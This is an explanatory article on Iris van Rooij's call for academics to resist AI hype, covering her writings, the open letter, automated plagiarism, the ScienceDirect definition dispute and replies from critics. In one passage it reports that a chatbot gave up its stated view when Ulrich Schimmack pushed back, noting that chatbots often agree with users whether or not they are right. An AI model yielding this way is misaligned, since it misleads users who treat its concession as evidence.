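# Iris van Rooij's call for academics to resist AI hype

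## Who Iris van Rooij is and what the writings are

Iris van Rooij is a Dutch professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Since December 2022 she has argued that academics should resist ChatGPT and similar products in teaching and research, and stop promoting them. Her best-known statement of this position is a January 2023 blog post, *Stop feeding the hype and start resisting*. "AI hype" here means claims that AI products can do, or soon will do, more than the evidence supports. She followed the post with others, an open letter, several papers and a set of courses. She produced many of these with Olivia Guest, an assistant professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud, and a growing number of other colleagues.

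### Research on what minds and machines can compute

Van Rooij's curriculum vitae lists a master's degree in experimental psychology from Radboud (1998) and a doctorate in cognitive psychology from the University of Victoria in Canada (2003). She was an assistant professor in Radboud's artificial intelligence department from 2007 and an associate professor from 2015, according to *New professor Iris van Rooij asks the critical questions of Artificial Intelligence*, a profile in the university magazine Vox. The Dutch Network of Women Professors (LNVH) dates her full professorship to 1 July 2021 in *Iris van Rooij*. She now heads the Department of Cognitive Science and AI, according to a short biography in *Critical AI Literacy for Research Integrity* (van Rooij, 2026).

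An older Radboud University staff page lists computational complexity theory as van Rooij's special expertise. Researchers in this branch of mathematics study how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. For example, a salesperson might want the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 trips to compare, and with 20 there are about 60 million billion. There are faster methods than checking every trip, but nobody has found one that is exact and stays fast on every large case, and most experts doubt that one exists. Cognitive scientists can use such results to test theories of the mind. If a theory implies that people solve a problem of this kind exactly, whatever its size, in a second or two, the theory needs revising, because no brain could do that much work in that time. The same limits hold for computers, and in 2024 van Rooij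 and colleagues applied this kind of mathematics to claims about AI.

She has also worked on how psychologists build theories. According to NIAS's *Rooij, Iris van*, her project as a Distinguished Lorentz Fellow at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study began from the concern that psychology had spent a decade reforming experiments and statistics while neglecting theory. She proposed borrowing formal tools from computer science and philosophy. This background explains why her later polemics target a class of commercial AI products and the way universities have adopted them, rather than artificial intelligence as a field of study, which is her own field.

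### Language models and what universities faced in 2022

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers build one by running the program over a huge amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "The capital of France is", the word "Paris" gets a high score because it often followed those words in the training text. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, trained such a model further on sample answers and people's ratings of its output so that it would respond to requests in conversation. Companies have since added web search and training on problems with checkable answers, but the large chatbots still write mainly by predicting one piece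 at a time.

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues criticized language models as "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random). They argued that a model strings words together according to how such words combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean, and that any sense a reader finds in the result comes from the reader. A stochastic parrot in this sense can still produce a sentence that nobody has written before.

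That point often got lost. ZME Science, in an article on ChatGPT, reduced the 2021 paper to the claim that models repeat existing information and never truly produce anything new. In Penn State's *Beyond memorization*, a report on research into copying by text generators, the researcher Dongwon Lee used the phrase to explain why plagiarism by such systems is unsurprising. So by early 2023 the phrase was used to make two criticisms, that the models have no grasp of meaning and that they copy. Van Rooij makes both, but they need different evidence. For the criticism about meaning, she cites Bender's work in an August 2025 post, republished by the law and technology web journal LLRX (2025), for the view that language models can only "create plausibly sounding text with no concern for truth".

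OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, in the middle of the academic year. Universities rely heavily on essays to make students think through a subject and to check that they have done so. Within weeks, Koplin and Hatherley (2022), two philosophers at Monash University in Australia, warned in *It has become possible to use cutting-edge AI language models to generate…* that the new models could write convincing school and undergraduate essays. Comparing a student's text with existing texts, the usual defence against plagiarism, does not work well on sentences that a program has just composed. Staff were also tempted to use ChatGPT. Chrisinger (2023), in *It's Not Just Our Students*, described academics everywhere trying it out, with little agreement on the rules for using it in their own writing.

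### From two blog posts to joint papers

Van Rooij's first contribution was *Against automated plagiarism*, which she published on her own site on 29 December 2022, a month after the release. She was its sole author and wrote it for fellow academics. "Automated plagiarism" is her name for presenting a model's text as one's own scholarship when that text draws on other people's work without credit. She wanted to class such use as a breach of research integrity at a time when many colleagues were discussing it as a convenience.

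The post did not calm the discussion, and within weeks she wrote a second, *Stop feeding the hype and start resisting*. It was again written for academics, but it covered the profession's whole response to the technology rather than one form of misconduct. "Academics should be a voice of reason," she wrote, in a passage that LLRX reprints, and she asked them to teach students to recognise misleading claims by technology companies. She published another post, *Critical lenses on 'AI'*, on 29 January 2023. By August 2025 she had placed the first two posts on Zenodo, a public research repository that gives each deposit a permanent identifier, so that scholars can cite them as they would a paper.

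The next text in the series was a 2024 Radboud press release, *Don't believe the hype: AGI is far from inevitable*, which van Rooij and Guest wrote for journalists and the general public. They disputed the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is only a matter of time. The release was based on "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science", a mathematical paper in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*. The paper has six authors, with van Rooij first and Guest second, according to the *Resources* list of a Radboud summer school. Its title fits the distinction between field and product, since the six want to reclaim AI as a tool for building theories of the mind.

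On 27 June, Guest, van Rooij, Suarez Estrada and colleagues (2025) sent an open letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, to the Dutch universities, the universities of applied sciences and their executive boards. They called on the boards to resist AI in university software, ban its use for student assignments and stop normalising the hype, and asked for protection of academic freedom and critical debate. The letter lists 31 academics as senders, 15 from Radboud and the rest from nine other institutions, including the universities of Leiden, Twente and Utrecht. Several are computer scientists or AI researchers, but the list also includes a microbiologist, an astronomer and a professor of literature and law. Three months later, van Rooij (2025) wrote in *Waardengedreven AI* ("Value-driven AI") that more than 1,200 people had signed, including students and support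 staff. She wrote that post in Dutch, which is unusual on her site, with the coming national elections in mind.

On 12 August 2025 she published *AI slop and the destruction of knowledge*, again as sole author. "AI slop" is machine-generated text published in quantity without expert checking. While looking up how cognitive scientists use the term "domain-general", van Rooij had found a definition on ScienceDirect, the publisher Elsevier's article platform, that was labelled "AI-generated" and that she recognised as wrong. She wrote to the company and included the correspondence in the piece. A helpdesk employee replied that subject experts had written the summaries. Later the same day a second employee apologised, confirmed that a language model had produced the definition, and passed the complaint to the developers. Van Rooij was writing for researchers and teachers about to start a new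 academic year, and she wanted them to take a public stand and sign the open letter.

*Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) is the longest statement of the shared position. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in the journal *Digital Culture & Education*, volume 16, issue 2, in 2026. Guest is the first of its eighteen authors and van Rooij the last, and fifteen of the eighteen had been among the 31 senders of the open letter. The paper is therefore largely the same group's fuller case, with references. Guest and colleagues write for other academics, whom they hope to "inform and convince", and explain why universities should counter the AI industry's marketing and safeguard independent scholarship. Radboud University's press release, *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, presents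 Guest as lead author and van Rooij as co-author.

In October, Guest and van Rooij published the preprint *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists*, which warns their own discipline against exaggerated claims about AI, such as the idea that AI products can replace human participants in experiments. The last preprint of the year, *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies* by Guest, Suarez and van Rooij (2025), followed on 2 December. Critical AI literacy is the ability to judge claims about AI and the interests behind them, as distinct from skill in using the products. The paper divides it into five overlapping dimensions: conceptual clarity, critical thinking, decoloniality (attention to how technology continues colonial relations of power), respect for expertise, and "slow science". It is written for researchers and teachers. Zenodo had counted about 6,300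 downloads of the paper by late November 2026.

Van Rooij alone wrote the two founding posts and the post on AI slop, and she is first author of the 2024 paper and its press release. From the open letter onwards, Guest is named first on the main joint texts. Guest is also named first on two shorter pieces from 2025, which Guest lists in *Critical AI*: "AI Is Hollowing Out Higher Education", written with van Rooij for the commentary site Project Syndicate, and "No AI Gods, No AI Masters", written with van Rooij, Barbara Müller and Marcela Suarez. Commentators who treat the position paper as van Rooij's own leave out seventeen people. Van Rooij can also be given too little credit, since she published the central demand, that academics resist, under her name alone more than two years before the letter.

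### Talks and teaching

The group is based in the Critical AI Literacy (CAIL) project at Radboud's School of Artificial Intelligence. Van Rooij leads the project with Suarez, a lecturer in critical intersectional perspectives on AI. An early project page, Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)*, says the project was set up because schools and universities had no teaching on the subject while AI systems were spreading through courts, clinics, newsrooms and police work. The project is meant for a much wider public than the blog. According to Radboud University's *The CAIL research project in the media*, the team develops material for primary and secondary school pupils and their teachers, for students, and for the people who run and govern schools.

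In 2025 van Rooij organised a symposium on critical AI literacy with Müller and Leonard Block Santos. Its stated purpose was to equip people to resist AI hype and the harm AI does. Guest links to the recording on her page. She and van Rooij have given joint interviews, including one to Kent Anderson and Joy Moore on protecting science from AI. In 2026 they discussed AI, knowledge work and education for a series called "A Popular School Against AI". The themes of a lecture and panel at Radboud University's Center for Sustainability Challenges included students' loss of skills, the environmental harm of AI, the responsibility of universities and a call to resist the uncritical adoption of AI in education.

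The programme has broadened through its summer schools. Suarez and Johan Kwisthout, another Radboud professor, helped organise a course on critical AI literacy and sustainability in June 2025 (Radboud University, *Summer School Critical AI Literacy*). It ended on 27 June, the date on the open letter. Suarez, Guest and van Rooij planned a five-day successor with a more combative title for 22 to 26 June 2026. Van Rooij (2026) announced it to students, academics and public-sector professionals in *Critical AI Literacies for Resisting and Reclaiming*. The course required no prior knowledge, but participants had to be willing to carry out a group project on resisting AI hype in a setting of their choice. Another aim, listed on the Radboud University course page, comes directly from van Rooij's research. It is to understand how the science of human cognition can help people resist the hype.

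The latest event van Rooij and Suarez announced was a workshop on critical AI literacy for research integrity, scheduled for 3 December 2026 in Nijmegen as part of the annual symposium of the Netherlands Research Integrity Network. It covered a new standard on the use of technology in the Dutch code of conduct for research, which van Rooij had helped to write. Van Rooij recommended six texts to participants, including the code itself, the three-author paper of December 2025, and *Against automated plagiarism*, which was by then almost four years old.

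## The case for resisting AI in teaching and research

Van Rooij's argument has four parts, spread across several texts. She accused users of language models of automated plagiarism in the 2022 post and appealed to academics' public duty in the 2023 post. The August 2025 post on AI slop is about the displacement of expertise, and the open letter has the fullest version of the argument about students. The parts support one another because a university that stops training students to read and write critically will later have fewer people who can spot a machine's mistakes. The position paper adds an account of why universities adopted AI products so readily.

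### Automated plagiarism

Suppose a researcher pastes three paragraphs from ChatGPT on theories of memory into a paper. Van Rooij's charge that the researcher has taken credit for other people's work rests on three premises: the model's text derives from what other people wrote, nobody can trace which people, and the researcher presents the text as scholarship. If all three are true, the charge holds even if no sentence matches anything in print. The open letter *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* makes the same complaint, describing the output of AI models as "generally citationless" and cut off from the "web of scholarship that it steals from".

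This fits the usual definition of plagiarism fairly well. *Automated plagiarism* (Martin, 2026) defines it as using others' creations, including their ideas, as if they were one's own, without appropriate attribution. Dutch universities have endorsed a demanding version of the rule. Karen Maex, then rector of the University of Amsterdam, wrote in the preface to a collection for their national association, *Plagiarism in Academic Research and Education* (Maex, Soeharno and colleagues, 2021), that researchers who do not credit the insights they build on "are not real researchers". By that standard, scholars must credit the insights they use as well as avoid copying sentences.

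Martin distinguishes four things a writer can take from others: exact words, a paraphrase, a set of references, and ideas. He argues that newer models rarely repeat long passages, but they rework many sources at once, copy references from papers that cited them, and use ideas without acknowledgement. His evidence is research by Dongwon Lee and colleagues at Penn State, who found copied wording, paraphrase and borrowed ideas in machine-written text, and more of all three in larger models. Further training on narrower material reduced verbatim copying but increased the other two. The results apply only to GPT-2, a 2019 model, according to Science 2.0's *AI language models like ChatGPT may paraphrase without citing the source*, and nobody can run the test on a newer model unless its developer opens the training data. Van Rooij's premise is that the sources are untraceable, which also makes her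 charge hard to prove in any particular case.

Martin and van Rooij mean slightly different things by "automated plagiarism". For van Rooij, the person who presents the text commits the plagiarism. Martin counts the model as a plagiarist too, so a student who hands in its text without acknowledgement "plagiarises from a plagiariser". He concedes that a program has no purpose and cannot intend to deceive. Van Rooij's version is easier to defend because it requires only that a person put their name to the text.

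Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a researcher whose ChatGPT draft reproduces insights from an obscure 1975 paper that the researcher has never come across. They call this the "provenance problem". It is harder to say what this researcher did wrong than it is with an ordinary plagiarist, who knows the source and hides it, because the researcher could not name the 1975 author. But the researcher does know that the text has sources and that the model has not supplied them. Van Rooij's charge of plagiarism makes most sense as a charge of recklessness about other people's credit. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT only partly answers it, because disclosure corrects the false claim to authorship but still gives the 1975 author no credit.

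Human writers lose track of their sources too. Martin mentions cryptomnesia, in which people forget where they read an idea and take it for their own. He also cites 1980s work by MacRoberts and MacRoberts, who found that citations capture only a small fraction of the influences on a scientific paper. So scholars cannot be held to perfect credit. But a scholar who has read the literature can often recognise a debt when a colleague points it out, and can check it before publishing. Someone who pastes in a model's paragraph hasn't done the reading needed to do this.

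In *Forget Plagiarism*, a 2025 editorial in *Bioethics*, Savulescu and Schuklenk take the opposite view. They argue that plagiarism is a "functionally obsolete" concept because universities can no longer police it. A plagiarist can run stolen text through ChatGPT until the detection software passes it. They cite an experiment by Halaweh and Refae in which ChatGPT kept paraphrasing its own text until every detector tried had failed. They would remove the word "plagiarism" from the rules, keep the bans on duplicate publication and other misconduct, and ask authors to state in detail what is original in a work and what they contributed. They argue that it does not matter for the growth of knowledge whether a person or a model wrote the text.

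Most of this argument is about enforcement. Savulescu and Schuklenk still call a person who passes off someone else's discovery a fraudster, and doing so is still wrong when it is hard to detect. Their replacement also has the provenance problem. To judge whether an idea is original, readers need to know whether somebody else had it first, and an author who got it from a model may be unable to tell them. The main disagreement with van Rooij is about what research is for. Savulescu and Schuklenk rank useful knowledge above personal credit, whereas by Maex's standard giving credit is a necessary part of research.

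Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) describes a commentary that takes a middle position. The commentary keeps the concept of plagiarism of ideas, because such plagiarism erodes trust among scientists, but it accepts AI-assisted writing and holds researchers responsible for checking the output and attributing it properly. That would meet van Rooij's objection only if checking could find the sources, and in a case like the 1975 paper it might well not.

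Her charge of plagiarism is strongest when someone takes a specific idea from a model without looking for its source. It is much weaker for language editing. Martin notes that having a copyeditor or a friend correct spelling and grammar has never counted as plagiarism, so using software for it should not count either. The charge is also weak for common knowledge, since a biologist writing about evolution need not cite Darwin. Chatbots that search the web now often link to the pages they draw on, so a conscientious user can read and cite them. This does not help with text the model writes from its training alone.

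### Academics as a voice of reason

In the 2023 post, van Rooij discusses how academics talk about the technology as well as what they write. Students and journalists cannot easily judge a new product, so they look to people who know the subject and have nothing to sell. A professor who marvels at ChatGPT in a lecture or a newspaper gives it credibility that advertising cannot. Van Rooij thinks academics should instead uphold scientific integrity, critical reflection and public responsibility, the values she names in the passage that LLRX reprints. She wants students to understand the limits and risks of a technology that is becoming mainstream "at a dazzling speed and on a frightening scale".

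Van Rooij's own university, Radboud, had the kind of discussion she was worried about. Soon after ChatGPT's release, three of her colleagues gave their views in Voxweb's *How should Radboud University handle ChatGPT*. Inge Molenaar, an education researcher, compared the chatbot to the pocket calculator and suggested that students could have it draft an introduction and then improve it. The philosopher Anco Peeters thought students would use it "regardless". Jan Bransen, also a philosopher, proposed giving ChatGPT the exam questions and then examining students orally on the quality of its answers.

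Between them, the three raised concerns about factual errors, missing sources, prejudice in the training data, energy use and OpenAI's commercial interests, and none of them was simply marvelling. Bransen's exercise would even train students in the critical reading that van Rooij wants them to learn. Van Rooij's argument works well against praise of AI, but it needs another premise to count against using it critically in class.

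In their December 2025 paper on critical AI literacies, Guest and colleagues assert that AI must not be allowed to drive change in education or research, "even positive change". They say teachers should start from shared values and goals and ask what serves them. On this view, the Voxweb discussion about teaching went wrong at the start, when a company's product launch set the agenda. The position is coherent but demanding, because it also rules out changes that a product prompts but teachers might welcome on reflection.

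### Expertise and the ScienceDirect definition

The argument about expertise is that readers need to know a subject to notice a language model's mistakes, because the mistakes are as fluent as its correct statements. Readers who don't know the subject can judge only by fluency, and they are the main users of definitions and summaries. In the Voxweb article, Peeters called this a paradox, since one almost has to be an expert in a subject to judge how useful ChatGPT is for it.

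Van Rooij's dispute with ScienceDirect over its definition of "domain-general" is her best example. The term describes mental processes that work across many kinds of content, rather than those specialised for, say, faces or language. Before complaining, she considered whether the paper the definition linked to used the term in an unusual way, and found that it did not.

On 6 August 2025 she asked the platform whether authors had consented to links from their articles to such summaries, whether her own papers would get them too if she published with Elsevier, whether the company knew that the summaries were false, and whether it would remove them. The first employee, who denied that the summaries were machine-written, said that the company used machine learning only to find relevant passages in its reference works. Van Rooij replied with a screenshot of the label on the definition. She added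 a second definition, from one of the platform's topic pages, which differed from the first and was also wrong.

The second employee withdrew the denial and accepted that some definitions "may not be in line with other experts view". This wording presents an error as a disagreement among experts, although no expert had written the definition.

The answer about consent also changed. The first employee wrote that authors agree to the links when they sign their contract with Elsevier. The second wrote that the company needs no consent because publishers own the rights to the papers. Either way, a published article can contain a link to a machine-written definition that the article's authors have never seen, and a student who follows the link from a respected paper has some reason to trust the definition.

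The case supports van Rooij's argument. Although the text carried a label, an employee whose job was to answer questions about the site still got the text's origin wrong, so labelling alone does little. Checking the source would not have helped a novice either, because, as van Rooij notes, the second definition's wording resembled the linked article, and only someone who knew the field would see that the authors meant something else.

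She also told the company that language models "by design cannot generate reliable, meaningful text", and that removing the feature was therefore the only solution. A few bad definitions do not prove such a general claim. Her objection stands without it, because some definitions are wrong and the readers who rely on them cannot tell which. But anyone deciding whether to keep the feature would want to know how often its definitions are wrong, and the correspondence contains no figure.

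### What students lose

The open letter argues that a degree certifies that its holder has certain skills. It says the purpose of academic training is to learn to handle problems that nobody has solved before, rather than to solve problems as quickly as possible, and that students learn this by reading, writing and forming their own opinions. A teacher who has read hundreds of essays on the causes of the First World War doesn't need another, but writing one makes a student weigh the explanations against one another. If a model does the weighing, the student can hand in an essay without doing that exercise, and the university ends up "rubber-stamping" degrees.

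In Radboud University's press release on the position paper, Guest also argues that students who learn through automation without learning how and why things work cannot solve the problem when something breaks. The open letter's reading list includes a classic statement of this worry, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". Bainbridge observed that automating a process leaves people with the hardest part of the job, stepping in when it fails, while depriving them of the practice they need to do it. In universities, this connects the argument about students to the one about expertise, because today's students are the people who will have to catch wrong definitions in twenty years.

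The argument assumes that students hand over the thinking itself. It applies fully to a student who submits a generated essay, but much less to one who writes a draft and then asks a chatbot to find the weak points. The senders do not make that distinction. They write that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning", an empirical claim that needs studies to support it. They do side with students against the companies, and condemn as false the marketing claim that students are lazy or cannot write. Guest adds in the press release that large numbers of students would favour banning ChatGPT and similar tools in universities.

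### Industry influence and the tobacco comparison

In the position paper, Guest and colleagues blame the AI industry's influence for how little universities resisted adopting its products. They argue that this influence works partly through language, with companies using phrases like "generative AI" to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. They also reject several assumptions that they trace to the industry: that academics must embrace the future, that the current wave of hype is unique, that it makes sense to talk about AI systems as if they were people, and that all students now cheat or all need to use AI.

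Inevitability is the most important of these assumptions. Once a university accepts that AI is coming whatever it does, it stops asking whether to adopt a product and discusses only how. Peeters' remark that students will use ChatGPT regardless is a mild example. In the press release, van Rooij objects that AI often enters classrooms "without proper debate or consent", and Guest calls inevitability a marketing frame. The paper also disputes the idea that this hype is unique, quoting confident claims about AI going back some 70 years. *70 years of AI hype* (2025) describes these quotations as especially striking. They are a good reason to distrust forecasts by people with something to sell, but they don't show what a present-day system can do, which has to be tested.

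The position paper and the open letter both compare the AI industry to the tobacco and petroleum industries. In the press release, Guest explains that cigarette companies long cited university research they had subsidised as evidence that their products were healthy. Van Rooij adds that the AI industry now funds much academic research on AI, which creates a similar risk of distortion.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) had compared the methods of large technology companies with those of the tobacco industry in more detail. It argued that funding academics improves a company's public image, gives it influence over events and decisions at universities, affects which questions scientists choose to study, and helps it find sympathetic academics. It held that funding creates bad incentives whatever anybody intends, and did not accuse the companies of deliberately buying researchers.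 *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example from the debate on regulation, an openly political article with seventeen authors, five of whom had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

The comparison with the tobacco industry holds for money and conflicts of interest. A university that would not let a tobacco company pay for its lung cancer research without strict safeguards should be equally careful when an AI company pays for research on AI in education. Disclosure and independent funding make sense in both cases, even if the product turns out to be useful.

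The tobacco comparison is weak as a comparison of products. Cigarettes kill a large share of long-term smokers and have no benefit that comes close to offsetting this. The effects of language models depend on how they are used, and some of the harms van Rooij lists are still disputed. Tobacco companies also knew much more about the dangers than they admitted, as their internal documents later showed, and critics would need similar evidence about AI companies to extend the comparison that far. Cigarette makers used academics mainly to spread doubt about harm, whereas the position paper mostly criticizes exaggerated claims of usefulness. Petroleum is the better parallel because it is useful, whole economies depend on it, and the harm it does falls largely on people other than the buyer. But few people would conclude that a university should immediately stop using petroleum altogether, so this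 parallel supports a less absolute conclusion about AI.

The position paper is less absolute about research than its tone suggests. It applies five principles to the use of AI in research: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. Researchers should not use AI secretly or make unfounded claims about it. They should use only products validated for the specific scientific purpose, and the software should be open source and its results reproducible. The work should be free of AI companies' agendas, and it should not break the law or harm people, animals or the environment. Most commercial chatbots would fail the openness requirement, but a small open model that a linguist has tested for one task could meet all of these standards.

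### What the open letter demands

The senders of the open letter put five demands to the boards of Dutch universities:

1. Resist the introduction of AI into university software, whether from Microsoft, OpenAI or Apple, and stop giving away data for training models.
2. Ban the use of AI for student assignments, in the same way that universities ban essay mills, the companies that sell ready-made essays.
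3. Stop normalising AI hype and the industry's false claims about what its products can do.
4. Strengthen the academic freedom of staff to enforce these principles in their classrooms, in their research and on the computer systems they have to use.
5. Sustain critical thinking about AI, in discussions free from the conflicts of interest that industry funding causes.

The classroom ban is the most concrete of these and the hardest to carry out. The senders write that it is not their role to police cheating, but a ban that nobody polices depends on students' good will. Savulescu and Schuklenk dismiss unenforceable bans on language models in academic writing as little more than "virtue signaling". The comparison with essay mills partly answers this objection. Universities also have trouble catching bought essays, but they keep banning them because honest students learn from the ban what the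 assignment is for.

The ban is also in tension with the demand for academic freedom. The senders want teachers to be free to refuse AI, but they also want boards to forbid it for assignments. A lecturer who agreed with Molenaar and wanted students to improve a chatbot's draft would lose a freedom that the senders claim for themselves. The senders could reply that teachers already follow common rules on plagiarism, but that assumes AI use belongs in the same category.

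In the letter's opening paragraph, outside the list, the senders call for "reconsidering any direct financial relationships" between Dutch universities and AI companies. They do not ask the boards to end every such relationship, and they do not say whether they mean research grants, software contracts or both.

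## How colleagues and commentators responded

The open letter has more than 1,200 signatures, but Dutch experts disagree sharply about what role generative AI such as ChatGPT should have in the future of science. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute for science and technology policy, described this split in a report and urged those involved to make choices together soon (Monterie, 2026, *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap*).

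Van Rooij's critics do not defend careless use of chatbots. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack shares her worry but thinks academics can learn to use them well. Others think that she and her co-authors, or critics of AI hype in general, are attacking the wrong thing.

### Refusal, and a stolen theorem

The anthropologist Donna Lanclos, who studies education and technology, thanked van Rooij on social media for her call for resistance, but said she would use the word "refusal". She wrote that "we need to reject not just the thing itself but the framing" that its makers try to impose on academics. For example, a faculty that resists a chatbot by allowing it only in some courses still accepts the company's framing, in which the question is how much to use it. If the faculty instead started from the purpose of each course, it might never need to discuss the chatbot.

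Van Rooij kept the word "resist", but in substance the position paper is closer to Lanclos's refusal, because it rejects the industry's vocabulary and its talk of inevitability along with the products. Refusal also demands more of supporters. A lecturer who wants to keep chatbots out of first-year essays but finds them useful for programming would have trouble supporting it, but could still support resistance.

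Two of van Rooij's Radboud colleagues, the digital security specialist Bart Jacobs and the communication scholar Margot van Mulken, reached a related conclusion from a different starting point. In *Heb je een goed idee?* ("Have you got a good idea?", 2023), they imagine a mathematician who proves a new theorem and asks ChatGPT to polish the English in the paper before submitting it. A reviewer then asks ChatGPT whether the theorem is new. ChatGPT answers no because the mathematician has already entered the theorem into it, and the journal rejects the paper. Even if the mathematician had not used ChatGPT, the first reviewer's question would have disclosed the theorem, and a second reviewer who asked would be told it was not new.

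This reverses van Rooij's charge of automated plagiarism, since here the academic who uses the chatbot loses credit. It also exaggerates how fast a theorem could leak, because a company would first have to save the conversation and train a later version of the language model on it. Jacobs and van Mulken anticipate part of this objection. They quote OpenAI's promise not to train on data that customers send through its API, the connection programmers use, but point out that OpenAI can change its terms at any time and that a competitor might make no such promise. They also admit that the reviewer should never have rejected a paper based on ChatGPT's output.

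Their main argument, which does not depend on the story, is that research has to meet standards of integrity and reproducibility, and they think ChatGPT fails both because it gives no grounds for its answers and may answer the same question differently the next time. To support the point about reproducibility, they cite a clause in OpenAI's terms saying that output "may not be unique across users". That clause means that two users may get the same text, so it is poor evidence for variation, but anyone can confirm the variation by asking a question twice. They contrast ChatGPT with Wikipedia, where articles give references, and with open-source software, where each person's contribution remains recognisable.

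Jacobs and van Mulken also call ChatGPT a stochastic parrot, and their complaint about missing references is much like the open letter's. But they do not mention van Rooij or ask anyone to abstain. They conclude that ChatGPT can at most suggest a direction for further research, as search results can. Van Rooij could reply that a search result leads to a page with an author, whereas a chatbot's suggestion without a link may send a researcher looking for a source that doesn't exist.

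### The charge of research misconduct

In their October 2025 preprint for psychologists, Guest and van Rooij made a much stronger claim. Schimmack quotes them as writing that "ultimately, contemporary AI is research misconduct". According to him, they argue by analogy that a chatbot's invented facts and references resemble fabrication, that its patchwork text resembles plagiarism, and that relying on a company's secret model undermines transparency and independence.

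Schimmack responded on his blog, Replication Index, in *Is Using AI in Science Really “Research Misconduct”?* He agrees that uncritical use of AI is a problem, but says the same is true of uncritical use of statistics, peer review and published articles. He objects that Guest and van Rooij treat all use of AI as bad use. He distinguishes submitting a chatbot's paper without checking it, which is uncritical, from asking a chatbot for code or counterarguments and then evaluating what it produces.

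His examples come from his own work. AI has helped him write and debug code and explore unfamiliar software packages. It also helped him simulate data and find a new regression method that improves his index of how replicable published research is, and he tested the method himself. He has used it as a sparring partner in a dispute over statistical power, and as an editor, because English is his second language. He encourages his students to use it to clarify statistical concepts and summarise difficult texts.

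Schimmack then argues that anyone who equates AI with misconduct must show that all uses are misconduct, so one transparent, validated counterexample would disprove the claim. The logic is correct, but it refutes Guest and van Rooij only if they meant that every use is misconduct and at least one of his examples is sound.

Guest and van Rooij probably did not mean every use. The position paper they had both signed a month earlier permits software that is open, reproducible and validated for its scientific purpose. But the sentence Schimmack quotes has no such exception, so his literal reading is understandable. They could more defensibly have written that today's commercial chatbots do not meet the standards of research integrity, if that is what they meant.

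The coding example is sound because other researchers can read a finished program, run it and get the same results without using ChatGPT. Guest and van Rooij could object that the code derives from the work of uncredited programmers, and they might be right about an unusual algorithm. But the objection is weak for a routine loop or a command that draws a graph, which needs a citation no more than common knowledge does. They could also object to the dependence on a company, but integrity committees don't usually consider dependence alone to be misconduct.

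The consultation draft of the new Dutch national code of conduct, *Conceptversie NGWI 2026* (2025), generally defines a violation of research integrity as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The drafters, who included van Rooij, kept the range of punishable behaviour narrow because overly strict rules could hamper groundbreaking research and limit academic freedom. They also note that a researcher can be dismissed if a committee upholds a complaint, and that a complaint can damage the researcher's reputation even if it is not upheld. Under the draft's definition, a researcher who checks and discloses a few lines of routine code from ChatGPT has not committed misconduct, so Schimmack's counterexample works against the claim as worded.

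Some of his other examples are weaker. In the dispute over statistical power, the chatbot first repeated the view of his opponents, Pek and colleagues, then conceded when he challenged it. He took this as a sign that his arguments were solid. But chatbots often agree with a user who pushes back, whether or not the user is right, so the concession is much weaker evidence than one from Pek would have been.

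The post also shows how checking can fail. Schimmack explains that he debated the arguments with ChatGPT, had it summarise the discussion, and then read and lightly edited the summary. He takes full responsibility for the result. The published text still includes ChatGPT's reply to his draft ending, which starts "That's a powerful, candid postscript" and offers him a polished version that would be harder to dismiss as a personal attack. This doesn't affect his logic, but his case depends on users evaluating what a chatbot gives them, and even an experienced researcher arguing for this left in a paragraph addressed to himself.

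In *Against the “Against”*, a reply to the position paper on Replication Index, Schimmack again objects that the paper conflates critical and uncritical use of AI. He argues that chatbots can build students' skills, for instance when students use them to question a statistical model and check its assumptions interactively, or to get a plain summary of a difficult source before returning to the original. He compares avoiding AI altogether to making students search "dusty archives" when they could use online databases.

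In their position paper, Guest, van Rooij and their colleagues also distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable use, but they draw the line elsewhere. Schimmack focuses mainly on the user, who must disclose the use and check the output, while they focus largely on the product, because nobody outside the company can examine how a closed model reached its answer. Checking the result is usually enough for code, but not for a summary of a text that a student can't yet read, because the student is the person least able to notice a mistake. The instruction to go back to the original helps only if students follow it.

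Schimmack also replies in advance to several objections, including that non-native speakers who rely on ChatGPT merely become dependent on corporations. He answers that in practice universities do not pay for an editor for everyone who needs one, and that researchers already depend on tools such as Microsoft Word, LaTeX and R. The point about editors is a good one, and van Rooij's side needs an answer to it. The list of tools helps him less, because LaTeX, a typesetting system, and R, a programming language for statistics, are both free and open, so they have the properties that the position paper requires and ChatGPT lacks. He adds that open-source AI models exist too, which brings him close to the position paper's condition.

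His post ends by warning young researchers that academia is a cut-throat competition and that those who refuse AI will be left behind. This is some reason not to abstain alone, especially for someone on a temporary contract. But if people adopt a tool mainly because their rivals have it, a common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them. That is a reason for the open letter to address university boards rather than individual researchers.

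### Critics who would aim elsewhere

Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, disputes the word "uncritical" in the position paper's title. Downes (2025) writes that he can't think of anything academia adopts uncritically, and he considers AI the most criticized technology he has seen in his years in the field, more so than online learning. He also sees it as a sign of desperation that the authors cite a 2000 text by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to argue against neural networks, which underlie language models.

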